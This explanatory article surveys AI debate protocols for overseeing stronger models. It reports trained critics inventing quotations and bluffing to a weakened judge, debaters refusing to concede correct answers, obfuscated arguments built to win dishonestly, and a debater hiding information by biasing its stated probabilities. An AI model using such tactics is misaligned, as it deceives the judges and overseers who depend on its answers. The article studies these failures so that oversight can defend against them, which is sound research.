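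Every copy of Alice might refuse consistently, replying that Bob's question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues have only a hope for this case, which is that the honest debater can rephrase the question to remove the stated objection and, if that fails, show the judge the exchange as proof of evasion. They also argue that an evasive debater runs out of usable arguments, because it must eventually make specific claims to win. If its copy would not say whether a claim was true, the opponent can show the judge that answer as soon as the debater tries to rely on the claim.

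If Alice refuses to answer, she can lose the use of the disputed claim. Whether she also loses the debate depends on how much her case needs that claim and on whether the judge draws the right conclusion from her refusal. The argument also works best against the side that has to prove something, because a debater who only needs to create doubt can get much further without saying anything definite. Barnes and colleagues thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method. They also worried that cross-examination would give dishonest debaters new ways to delay or confuse a debate and force a draw.

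### Questions from the judge

A judge who asks the questions can pursue the point that matters to the verdict. Michael and colleagues gave judges a turn after each pair of speeches. In up to 750 characters, the judge could ask questions or tell a debater what it still had to prove. The judge also stated a probability for each answer. Debaters could see these probabilities and were scored on the final one, so a debater who dodged a question could see at once whether doing so had lowered the probability of its answer.

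The judge decided when to end the debate. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p was the probability the judge finally assigned to the correct answer and t was the number of times the judge had continued the debate. Further questions were worthwhile only if they were likely to raise log₂(p) by more than 0.05 per round. Debaters were not penalized for longer debates, because a penalty would have encouraged a debater who expected to lose to lose quickly.

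Questions from the judge worked poorly when the only expert was dishonest. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the sessions with a single human adviser that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence. Careful questioning sometimes drew it out, but unlike an opposing debater, the judge has not read the story and does not know which passage to ask for.

Judges also often reported that they could not reliably get GPT-4 to supply new quotations. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already been used by the debaters, compared with 3% for human debaters. This is one of the few published figures that come close to measuring unresponsiveness, although the repetition may reflect a lack of skill rather than deliberate evasion. Judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the sessions with a single AI adviser, which is no real difference. The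 average judge of an AI debate scored −1.20, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by tossing a coin at the start, because that would have avoided the penalty for extra rounds and the heavy penalty for confident mistakes.

Later tests of judge questions have also found little benefit. Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), studied debates about texts hidden from the judge and found that debate helped. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues let judges ask questions between rounds, added mathematics, coding and logic tasks, and found smaller benefits from debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a pilot in which judge questions had no significant effect on accuracy, which it describes as consistent with Khan and colleagues' result.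 The researchers therefore left judge questions out of their main experiments. Better questions might still help, but simply letting a judge ask questions has not been enough.

### Quotations that the judge can trust

If a question concerns what a source says, a checked quotation can replace much of the questioning. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story in each turn, and the software highlighted checked quotations so the judge knew they were word for word. Human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges were not simply reading it themselves.

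An AI judge may ignore whether text has been checked. Khan and colleagues marked quotations as verified or unverified, but with their first instructions the judge gave both kinds equal weight. They rewrote the instructions to explain the marks in more detail and add advice on reasoning, then tested the judge by changing one debater's verified quotations to unverified. Accuracy was high when the wrong side lost its verified quotations and low when the right side did, which showed that the judge was now discounting unverified quotations. This penalizes debaters who invent evidence, but also honest debaters who use the quotation system badly.

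In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic that, when facing a weakened judge, routinely invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed. A program could have caught the invented quotations by comparing them with the solution, which was in the transcript.

This kind of check confirms only that the quoted words appear in the source. If the trial report contains the sentence "Patients on the drug improved", Alice can quote it exactly and still avoid Bob's question about deaths. Bob then has to point out that the quotation does not answer his question, or quote the table himself.

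### Challenges that name their target

Evasion is easier when the objection is vague. If Bob says Alice's argument is weak, she can reply to whichever part she likes. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system that makes both the challenge and the reply more specific. Giovannelli and Kent designed it for questions with no settled answer, such as whether free will exists, rather than for supervising stronger models, but its rules could be used for either.

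Each debater's position is a numbered list of definitions, assumptions, pieces of evidence and claims, with a record of which items support which. A challenger attacks an item using a method from a permitted list, and the defender must refute, concede or defer. A separate AI adjudicator scores both sides and rules the criticism valid, the rebuttal valid, or the matter unresolved. If the criticism is valid, the defender must weaken its position in at least one place, whatever it said in reply.

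A calculation then carries the damage through the argument. Each item has a strength between 0 and 1, and no item can be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. In the default version, the strength of the overall position is

average strength of the claims × n / (n + 1),

where n is the number of claims. Suppose a debater has three claims, each with a strength of 0.8. The overall strength is 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. If the debater has to reduce a piece of evidence to 0.4, and two of the claims depend on it, those claims fall to 0.4 as well. The average is now 0.53 and the overall strength 0.4. The debater cannot give up the evidence and keep the conclusions at full strength.

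A debater who would lose a point by answering does better to defer, as long as the adjudicator does not treat the deferral as a failed defence. If the adjudicator finds the matter unresolved, the defender only has to add a note of uncertainty. Such notes have no strength value, so the formula subtracts nothing from the position's strength. To prevent this, a protocol could limit deferrals or bar a debater from relying on a claim while a challenge to it is still open.

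The rules also cannot ensure that the adjudicator is right. In one experiment, Giovannelli and Kent had an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural debate free will. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored only logic, and the believer did better when it scored only ethics, although the arguments were similar. The experiments tested how such settings change the course of a debate. They did not measure evasion or accuracy, because the questions had no answer key.

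### Does a longer exchange improve the verdict?

All these rules are based on the assumption that the judge benefits from hearing the debaters respond to each other. Michael and colleagues found some support for this in the human debates that judges got wrong. In 25% of them the judge stopped after the first round, and in 8% the judge stopped right after changing sides, so the debaters could not reply to the judge's latest reasoning. They suggested requiring another round in such cases. The sample was small and they did not test the rule, but it would be easy to try.

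*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measures the value of the first criticism separately from that of the later speeches. One model proposed a solution to a problem, and a critic decided whether it agreed. The judge saw either a full debate, in which each side then gave two speeches, or only the solution and the critic's opening. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The table shows how much the full debate improved on a single adviser, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often the judge worked through the solution itself before reaching a correct verdict.

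| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, single adviser | Judge checked, full debate | Judge checked, critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
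| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The last two gains were not statistically significant, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic's opening accounted for the whole improvement. The judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. That share fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions that it rejected hardly changed.

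The two weaker judges checked more often after a full debate than after the opening alone, but their verdicts did not improve. Hearing a reply may have made them look at the solution again without making them better at assessing it.

These results measure the accuracy of verdicts and don't include a count of evasive answers. They also provide little evidence about cross-examination, for two reasons. First, both sides wrote each speech at the same time, so a critic could ask a question in its first speech and get an answer in the solver's second, but had no turn left to use it. Second, the judge could see the problem and the entire solution, so there was no hidden evidence that questioning could reveal.

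Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments on little-known technologies used judges who lacked expertise. Debaters had three turns of at most 100 words, written simultaneously, and the judge asked them no questions. The protocol for a single adviser included questions from the judge. People's accuracy rose after the debates but not with the single adviser. Having an opponent in the exchange therefore seems to have helped people more than being able to ask questions, although the two formats differed in other ways too. The experiments did not vary the number of turns, so they cannot show whether a fourth would have helped.

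Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy. The accuracy of a group of people rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate, and was 62.2% after they discussed it. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. Debate also failed to correct some AI judges. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. All these figures measure accuracy, and nobody recorded whether the debaters answered each other.

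In training on mathematics problems, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that letting the solver reply to the critic before the judge decided helped when the judge was weak. Preliminary runs with their standard judge showed no advantage from the reply. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems on its own. With this judge, the version with a reply did best, followed by the version with only a criticism and then the solver without a critic, both in the solver's accuracy and in how closely the verdicts tracked the truth. Training with the weakened judge and a reply produced a solver nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and no reply.

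The debaters did not behave better. The critic still bluffed, and the solver answered with bold type, capitals and accusations. The judge nevertheless went back to examining mathematical details. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The researchers noted this behavior in a partly automated reading of the transcripts. Their figures cover the solver's answers, the judge's reliability and the rewards, but not evasion. They briefly tried allowing draws, but those runs did no better than training without a critic.

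The two findings about replies are compatible. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critics were not trained to win and could agree with the solver. Their mistakes were mostly missed errors, which a reply from the solver is unlikely to correct. The critics in the training experiment had learned to invent errors, which a solver can expose if it gets another turn. A reply probably helps most when training has taught the other side to bluff and the judge cannot detect the bluff alone.

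Even a good answer may fail to persuade the judge. In a separate test, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues gave the critic the correct verdicts during training and rewarded it for persuading the judge of them. The critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly became accurate when it only had to classify solutions as right or wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

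## How can a protocol separate evasion from an honest inability to answer?

Rules that force a reply work well when the debater has an answer to give. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a common situation in which the honest debater has none. Their team at OpenAI had dealt with most evasive tactics by giving debates a fixed structure, but dishonest debaters could still win by making an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false because it has a good argument for the opposite. But if the judge asks which step is wrong, it can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

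### One false claim among a hundred

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob has to contest a single sub-claim, and whoever is right about it wins the debate. If he picks at random, Alice wins 99% of the time, so training would teach her to argue like this.

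A rule that Bob must name the false sub-claim or lose would therefore punish him for a truthful "I do not know". But if the judge accepts "one of these is wrong, but I cannot tell which", a dishonest Bob can say the same about 100 true sub-claims, and no long argument could win. Checking a few sub-claims hardly helps. A judge who thinks the argument equally likely to be flawed or sound, and who finds one randomly chosen sub-claim true, should lower the chance of a flaw from 50% to 49.7%. After finding 50 different sub-claims true, the judge should still put it at 33%.

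Alice can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is, using a recipe in formal logic from Barnes and Christiano. To defend a false claim F, she picks any claim A that has an even chance of being true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. She then splits each assertion in a similar way, using a new even-chance claim each time. Exactly one assertion is false at every stage, and after seven rounds of splitting there are 128 assertions.

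As far as the team could tell, it could construct such arguments for every physics question it had been studying. Honest arguments did not look reliably different. Some contained about 30 claims before the team had written out even half of the argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater on it.

Bob's failure to find a flaw should count against him only if he could have found one. A judge might sometimes be able to tell whether he could. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. Bob can run a quick test which proves that the number has factors, but he cannot say where they are, because nobody can factor a number that large. Barnes and Christiano expected judges to cope with this example, since Bob could explain that factoring is hard but checking the proof behind his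 test is easy. In physics, though, an expert debater may distrust an argument because it seems to approach the problem in a messy way, and may be unable to justify that feeling to a layperson.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) suggests testing for ability directly. It shows that, in a formal model where debaters can answer "I don't know" as well as yes or no, Bob may have to examine every step to find the wrong one. To avoid this, Bob could challenge Alice to solve a problem similar to her sub-claims, in which he has planted a solution. In the factoring case, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to find a factor of the product. If she cannot, she had no good grounds for claiming that the original number has no factors in a given range. This test works for only some kinds of problem.

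Debaters could also express their uncertainty as a probability, if the scoring rewards honesty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater reports 98% while the dishonest one reports 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever came closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the probability it had given to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater's probability is only 1.02 times the honest one's if the claim is true, but the honest debater's is 200 times the dishonest one's if the claim is false.

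Better scoring did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably expose a flaw. The argument must be short enough for such checks to work, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong. Later researchers built formal protocols around each condition.

### Writing out every step

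The formal protocols allow debaters only a few moves and attach a payoff to each, so the judge never has to decide whether a reply was evasive. In the simplest form of doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al.), one debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to assess. The other, Bob, points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

People do not always agree about a step, so the full protocol uses probabilities:

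1. For each step, Alice states the probability that a human judge would answer yes.
2. Alice and Bob together produce a random number between 0 and 1. Each asks a separate copy of the other for a number, and they add the two and keep the fractional part. If either number is random, so is the result.
3. The step gets the answer yes if the random number is no larger than Alice's probability, and the argument continues from there.
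4. Bob accepts the step or aborts the debate.
5. If Bob aborts, the judge collects many human judgments on that step. Alice loses if her probability is too far from the share who said yes. Otherwise Bob loses.
6. If Bob never aborts, the answer to the last step decides the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice excludes one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob aborts, and Alice wins if about three quarters of the human raters see the flaw. The rules require Alice to answer with a number and Bob to abort at a particular step, so neither can be vague.

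Alice would have to expand each of the 100 sub-claims into steps that a person can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can accurately predict human judgment on any such step, so Bob can read the whole argument and point to the error. He no longer depends on a one-in-100 guess, but his work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the full argument. If each sub-claim takes 10,000 steps to justify, he must go through a million. The protocol prevents honest inability to answer, rather than detecting it, by admitting only arguments that both sides can check in full. This excludes anything an AI system knows but cannot spell out at a manageable length.

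The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument, but it depends on how much small errors affect the conclusion, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a constant K. Changing the probability at every step by a small amount changes the final probability by at most K times that amount, and the number of judgments needed is proportional to K². An argument that requires all of its 100 sub-claims to be true has a high K. If each is independently 99% likely instead of certain, the chance that all of them hold falls to 37%. The protocol saves human effort only if K is small compared with the square root of the number of steps. Even for K = 1, the constants used in the proof would require about 20 million judgments of a disputed step, so the result describes how the number of judgments scales and does not provide a practical procedure.

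### Making the critic state probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice leave most of her sub-claims unexpanded. An earlier version from 2025 defined one of its assumptions wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect, and the July 2026 version repairs it. Alice is the "prover" and Bob the "estimator":

1. Alice answers the original question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
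2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims, which also gives a probability for each one separately.
4. The system draws a set of true and false answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim that Alice split.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim. The debate continues from step 2 with that sub-claim and Bob's probability for it.
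6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining sub-claim is true.

In each round Alice receives

s × (v − p),

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's earlier estimate for the claim, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. That result comes from the random draw in step 4 or, in the last round, from the judge. Alice sets s to +1 if she thinks the estimate too low, −1 if she thinks it too high and 0 if she has no objection. Each round counts several times as much as the one before, so that Alice can recover her earlier losses once Bob contradicts himself or the judge contradicts him. She also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

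Now suppose Alice presents the 100 sub-claims, one of them false. Bob knows that the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of 0. He then reports that exactly one sub-claim is false and that it could equally well be any of them, so each is 99% likely to be true. Alice picks one and says that 99% is too low. If the judge finds it true, she gains 0.01, and if not, she loses 0.99. On average she gets

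0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

She does no better by saying that 99% is too high, because she would gain only if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw is.

If all 100 sub-claims are true and Alice knows it, a dishonest Bob might give the same estimates and pretend that there is a flaw somewhere. Alice again says that 99% is too low, and now she gains 0.01 every time. On average, Bob loses nothing when his ignorance is honest and 0.01 when he is pretending. This difference is small compared with the chance variation in the first case, where Alice's reward has a standard deviation of about 0.1. It would take on the order of 100 debates for the difference to stand out.

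Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of sub-claims because separate probabilities can hide a contradiction. If he said that each sub-claim was independently 99% likely, they would all be true 37% of the time, although he had given the conclusion a probability of 0. Alice could then gain by saying that his estimate for the conclusion was too low.

### Stability and the guarantee

The protocol is useful only for arguments whose conclusions are not too sensitive to errors in their sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. With 100 sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 100. Each sub-claim can have a 1% chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certain to be wrong, as in Bob's estimates above.

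Suppose the debate has d levels and every split is ρ-stable. If Alice can answer all the sub-claims that arise, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. This second guarantee does not require stability, so an obfuscated argument should not pay even if it is unstable. But a sound argument that is unstable will not pay either. An honest Alice who has no other way to support her answer will lose.

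Together, the two guarantees give a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response to it. If Alice goes first and both play almost optimally, she answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly, where ε reflects how closely the conditions hold. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions and does not ensure a correct answer to any particular one.

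Bob has to go second because the proof constructs his strategy for a particular Alice. The proof starts with uniform guesses and corrects them whenever Alice could tell them from the true answers. Each correction uses the true answers, which would take an infeasible amount of computation to find, so the proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists without showing how to find it. Developers would have to rely on training to find one.

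The calculation is also feasible only for a few sub-claims at a time, because the bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in a split. For q = 100, this factor is about 10^90. If Alice instead splits her claim in two, then splits the halves, and so on, an honest player still gains only a faint advantage per debate. A split into two parts that must both be true has ρ = 2, and she needs seven levels to reach 100 sub-claims, which compounds to 2⁷ = 128.

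Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that scientific and legal arguments, which combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, will often be stable. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one wrong step can ruin them. They suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using debate for the rest.

### Letting chance pick the sub-claim

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of problems without asking Bob for estimates:

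1. Alice splits the claim and says whether each sub-claim is true or false. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand combines these answers, and the result must match her answer to the main claim. If it does not, she loses.
2. Bob checks whether the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. If a calculation shows that it is, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves on to it.
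4. At the bottom level the judge answers the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

The calculation gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, such that any set of errors capable of overturning the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight for all the sub-claims is the conclusion's "fractional block sensitivity", which equals the stability constant ρ. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

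When all 100 sub-claims must be true, any single error overturns the conclusion, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 100. Suppose instead that the sub-claims are studies, that the conclusion holds if more than half of them support it, and that Alice counts 75 in favour. At least 25 of these must be wrong before the conclusion fails, so a weight of 1/25 each is enough, and ρ is 75/25 = 3. The table applies the formula to several cases. The last column shows how many times a developer would have to run the debate to have a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion.

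| How the conclusion depends on the 100 sub-claims | ρ | Minimum chance of hitting an error in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true | 100 | 1% | 299 |
| More than half must be true, Alice claims 51 | 51 | 2% | 152 |
| More than half must be true, Alice claims 67 | 3.9 | 25% | 11 |
| More than half must be true, Alice claims 75 | 3 | 33% | 8 |
| More than half must be true, Alice claims all 100 | 2 | 50% | 5 |

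The advantage grows with the number of levels. If each claim is split into 100 sub-claims, three levels produce a million final sub-claims. Bob reaches an error with a probability of at least 1 in 27 if every level has ρ = 3, but his chance could be as low as one in a million if every sub-claim had to be true.

In this protocol, Bob no longer needs an opinion on which part of the argument is false, but he does have to understand how the conclusion depends on its parts. Alice, however, must answer yes or no to every sub-claim. If she honestly does not know an answer, she has to find another way to divide the question.

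An honest Alice can still lose because of the limit on sensitivity. If the developers set it at 4, Bob can defeat any argument that needs all 100 sub-claims, even if they are all true. The rule excludes both sound and obfuscated arguments of this kind, because a few random checks could not distinguish them.

### What the newer protocol guarantees, and at what cost

Li and colleagues prove stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate offers. An honest Alice who has a suitable way of splitting the question always wins, whatever Bob does. If her answer is wrong, an honest Bob catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d in each run, however she argues. Repeated runs can bring this probability as close to 1 as the developers want. Honest play is therefore a dominant strategy for both, so neither has to predict or adapt to the other's play. Li and colleagues expect this to make training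 more stable. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas in prover-estimator debate Alice might be wrong about a few questions.

The number of runs needed grows in proportion to ρ^d, and Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better for the same set of sub-claims. If the judge's verdict may be wrong with a probability of at most ε, someone must put at least

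(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions to human judgment. For 100 sub-claims that must all be true, a 5% error rate requires at least 90 questions, which is little better than checking everything. This holds even if Bob is honest and everybody can see the complete set of sub-claims from the start.

The proof treats human judgment as a black box that can be consulted but not inspected, and it assumes that the final sub-claims are all different questions. Under those conditions, better rules for challenges and replies cannot make the 100-part argument work. Either Alice would need a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion, or the researchers would have to use some further fact about human judgment or about what the debaters can solve. Li and colleagues leave open whether either approach would succeed. They think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment closely enough to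 use the classical methods that avoid the limit.

### Steering with acceptable answers

Under these rules, a debater can only give a number, split a claim or contest a step, so it cannot change the subject, answer vaguely or insult its opponent. It may persist in a false claim, but gains nothing by doing so once the judge checks the claim. It still has some freedom in how it uses the permitted moves.

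*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* studies how a debater could use that freedom in the doubly-efficient protocol. Bob can win by aborting only if Alice's stated probability is clearly wrong, so she can change each probability slightly without being caught. In a debate about whether a bridge is safe, for example, she might want to convey whether neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not at issue. She adds a small amount Δ to each probability if the answer is yes and subtracts it if the answer is no.

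If Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is now the protocol's precision setting and not the number of levels, the bias changes Alice's chance of winning by at most about a percentage point. The information in the transcript about the hidden answer still grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until the answer is fully disclosed. Each reply answers the question accurately enough to satisfy the rules, and the verdict can be correct, yet Alice has influenced what a reader of the transcript will conclude about another matter.

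The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge a pattern as well as a single answer. He may object that Alice's probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last N rounds, and the judge upholds the objection if their average error is at least 1/(4d√N). With a window of 256 rounds, Alice almost always loses if she uses a constant bias of 1/(16d) or more. A window of 1,024 rounds does the same for a bias half that size. The judge has to check more rounds, and the guarantee covers only a constant bias. If Alice switched direction according to a pattern that her reader knew, her errors could cancel out in the average.

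Alice has similar freedom when she chooses how to split a claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that debaters in prover-estimator debate might hide information in the sub-claims, and they leave this problem for future work.

### Dividing a real question

All these protocols need a question that divides into parts and an accepted rule for combining the answers. The earlier question of whether a drug lowers mortality might divide into four: whether 30 of 500 patients died on the drug, whether 50 of 500 died on placebo, whether the trial assigned patients at random, and whether chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If all four must be true, ρ is 4 and a random check has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false conclusion. It is much harder to find an accepted rule for whether a regulator should approve the drug, because people disagree about how to weigh its benefits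 against its side effects. Going with the majority of studies is a simple rule, but it gives a trial of 50 patients the same weight as a trial of 50,000.

An evasive debater can exploit this step. If Alice offers "patients on the drug improved" as a sub-claim in support of lower mortality, checking the sub-claim may well show that it is true. The inference from improvement to lower mortality is still faulty, so somebody has to reject the split. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify whether a split is valid. Barnes and Christiano found that their human debaters produced misleading splits, so they added a question to every round about which answer the claims best supported, which let the honest debater contest the inference itself. The judge must still be able to tell whether an answer is relevant, but does so when a debater splits a claim instead of after each reply.

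The protocols also assume that the judge answers the small questions at the end reliably. Doubly-efficient debate allows people to disagree but takes their collective judgment as the standard of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave as an open problem what happens when that judgment is wrong on some questions.

A rough calculation for the protocol based on sensitivity suggests that the effect could be severe. With three levels and ρ = 3, a dishonest Alice might lose only 1 run in 27, so the developers would need 80 runs to have a 95% chance of catching her. If the judge got 5% of the final questions wrong, independently in each run, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 80 runs 98% of the time. If the developers treated a single loss as proof of a lie, they would judge her dishonest almost as often as they would a liar. They could instead compare how often debaters lose, since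 a liar would lose about 8% of runs and an honest debater 5%. But they would need many more runs and a good estimate of the judge's error rate to detect so small a difference.

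## How can a judge recognise an evasive answer, and how much should it count?

Most debates take place in ordinary language, where a debater can reply at length without answering. The judge has to decide whether a reply was evasive and, if so, how much less to believe the debater's claim.

Suppose Bob asks Alice how many patients died in each group of the drug trial. The judge can check three things:

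1. What the question asked for. Bob asked for two numbers. The judge should note this before reading the reply, and should split up a question with several parts, since a debater may answer one part and skip another.
2. Whether the reply supplies it. "6% of the 500 patients on the drug and 10% of the 500 on placebo" does, because the judge can work out the numbers. A precise but false number also answers the question, although it is a lie.
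3. Whether Alice could have supplied it. She could not if the report does not count deaths separately.

A reply that lacks the requested information is a non-answer, whether or not it is evasive. The judge can usually recognise a non-answer from the transcript, but needs other evidence, such as a quotation from Bob, to establish what the debater could have said. Without such evidence, the judge should record a non-answer and not assume a reason for it.

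### Lessons from political interviews

Researchers who study political interviews use similar criteria, though they usually can't check what the speaker could have said. In *Slippery politicians?* (The Psychologist, 2003), Peter Bull of the University of York counts a response as a reply only if it gives the information requested, and as a non-reply if it gives none of it. In 33 televised interviews, four British party leaders replied to 46% of questions on average. Bull and Kate Mayer have identified at least 35 ways of not replying, ranging from highly skilled to inept.

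*Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) separates speakers who openly opt out from those who give an evasive "answer", and points out that the second group's failure to answer is not obvious. The former British prime minister Theresa May mostly used such covert methods. According to the University of York's *Theresa May–the evasive prime minister*, she ignored the question in 43% of her evasive responses and answered a modified version of it in 26%. Alice would be answering a modified question if Bob asked how many patients had died and she told him how many had improved. A judge who had already noted Bob's question would be less likely to miss the change.

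An evasive answer can also be the fault of the question. Bull draws on a theory by Janet Bavelas and her colleagues, who found that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences. In 2001, for example, the interviewer David Dimbleby asked Tony Blair whether he was ashamed of British railways. "Yes" would have damaged his government, and "no" would not have been credible. Blair said he was not proud of them.

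Bull tested this explanation on six election programmes in which professional interviewers and members of the public questioned party leaders. He judged that 58% of the interviewers' questions put the politician in such a bind, compared with 19% of the public's. The politicians replied to 47% of the interviewers' questions and 73% of the public's. The 73% is close to the average reply rate of 79% in three televised interviews with people who were not politicians.

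A debater can set the same trap for an honest opponent. If Bob asks Alice, "Does this trial prove that the drug saves lives, yes or no?", "yes" overstates the evidence and "no" sounds as if she is backing away from her claim. Her best answer is to explain how strong the evidence is, and the judge should not call this evasive just because she avoided both words. If her claim is true, she can give the number of deaths without facing this problem.

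### What automatic classifiers can detect

Developers might want a program to flag non-answers, especially if they run thousands of debates. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to build such programs. The main dataset has 3,445 question-answer pairs from 287 interviews with four US presidents. Human annotators gave each answer one of nine labels, which fall into three classes. The replies below are invented answers to Bob's question about deaths.

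| Class | Label | Example | Gives both numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "30 on the drug and 50 on placebo." | Yes |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "6% of the 500 on the drug, 10% of the 500 on placebo." | Yes, after a calculation |
| Ambivalent | General | "Far fewer on the drug than on placebo." | No |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "30 on the drug." | Only one |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "What matters about the deaths is that doctors expected more." | No |
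| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Patients take the drug once a day." | No |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I will not give those figures." | No |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I do not know." | No |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean during treatment or over the whole trial?" | Not yet |

These labels describe how clearly someone replied, but not whether they were being evasive. An implicit reply can contain everything the judge needs. "I do not know" gets the same label whether or not it is sincere, and a request for clarification may be reasonable or a way to stall. Thomas and colleagues do not claim to detect dishonesty, and they warn against using a program's labels on their own as evidence about a politician.

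People find some of the labels hard to apply. Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Fleiss's κ, which is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Annotators of the American interviews almost always agreed on whether an answer was a clear reply or a clear non-reply (κ = 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed less when distinguishing "ambivalent" answers from either of these classes (κ = 0.65 and 0.71).

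In *PolERo*, Ștefan and Nisioi (2026) applied the same labels to 3,574 questions and answers from five Romanian presidents. Agreement was 0.84 for the three classes and 0.68 for the nine labels, but only 0.46 for general replies and 0.36 for deflection. In one of their examples, an interviewer asks whether forests are a matter of national security. The president calls them a matter of "national spirit" and says he is confident things will improve. The annotators labelled this "deflection" because he stays on the topic of forests without saying whether they concern national security.

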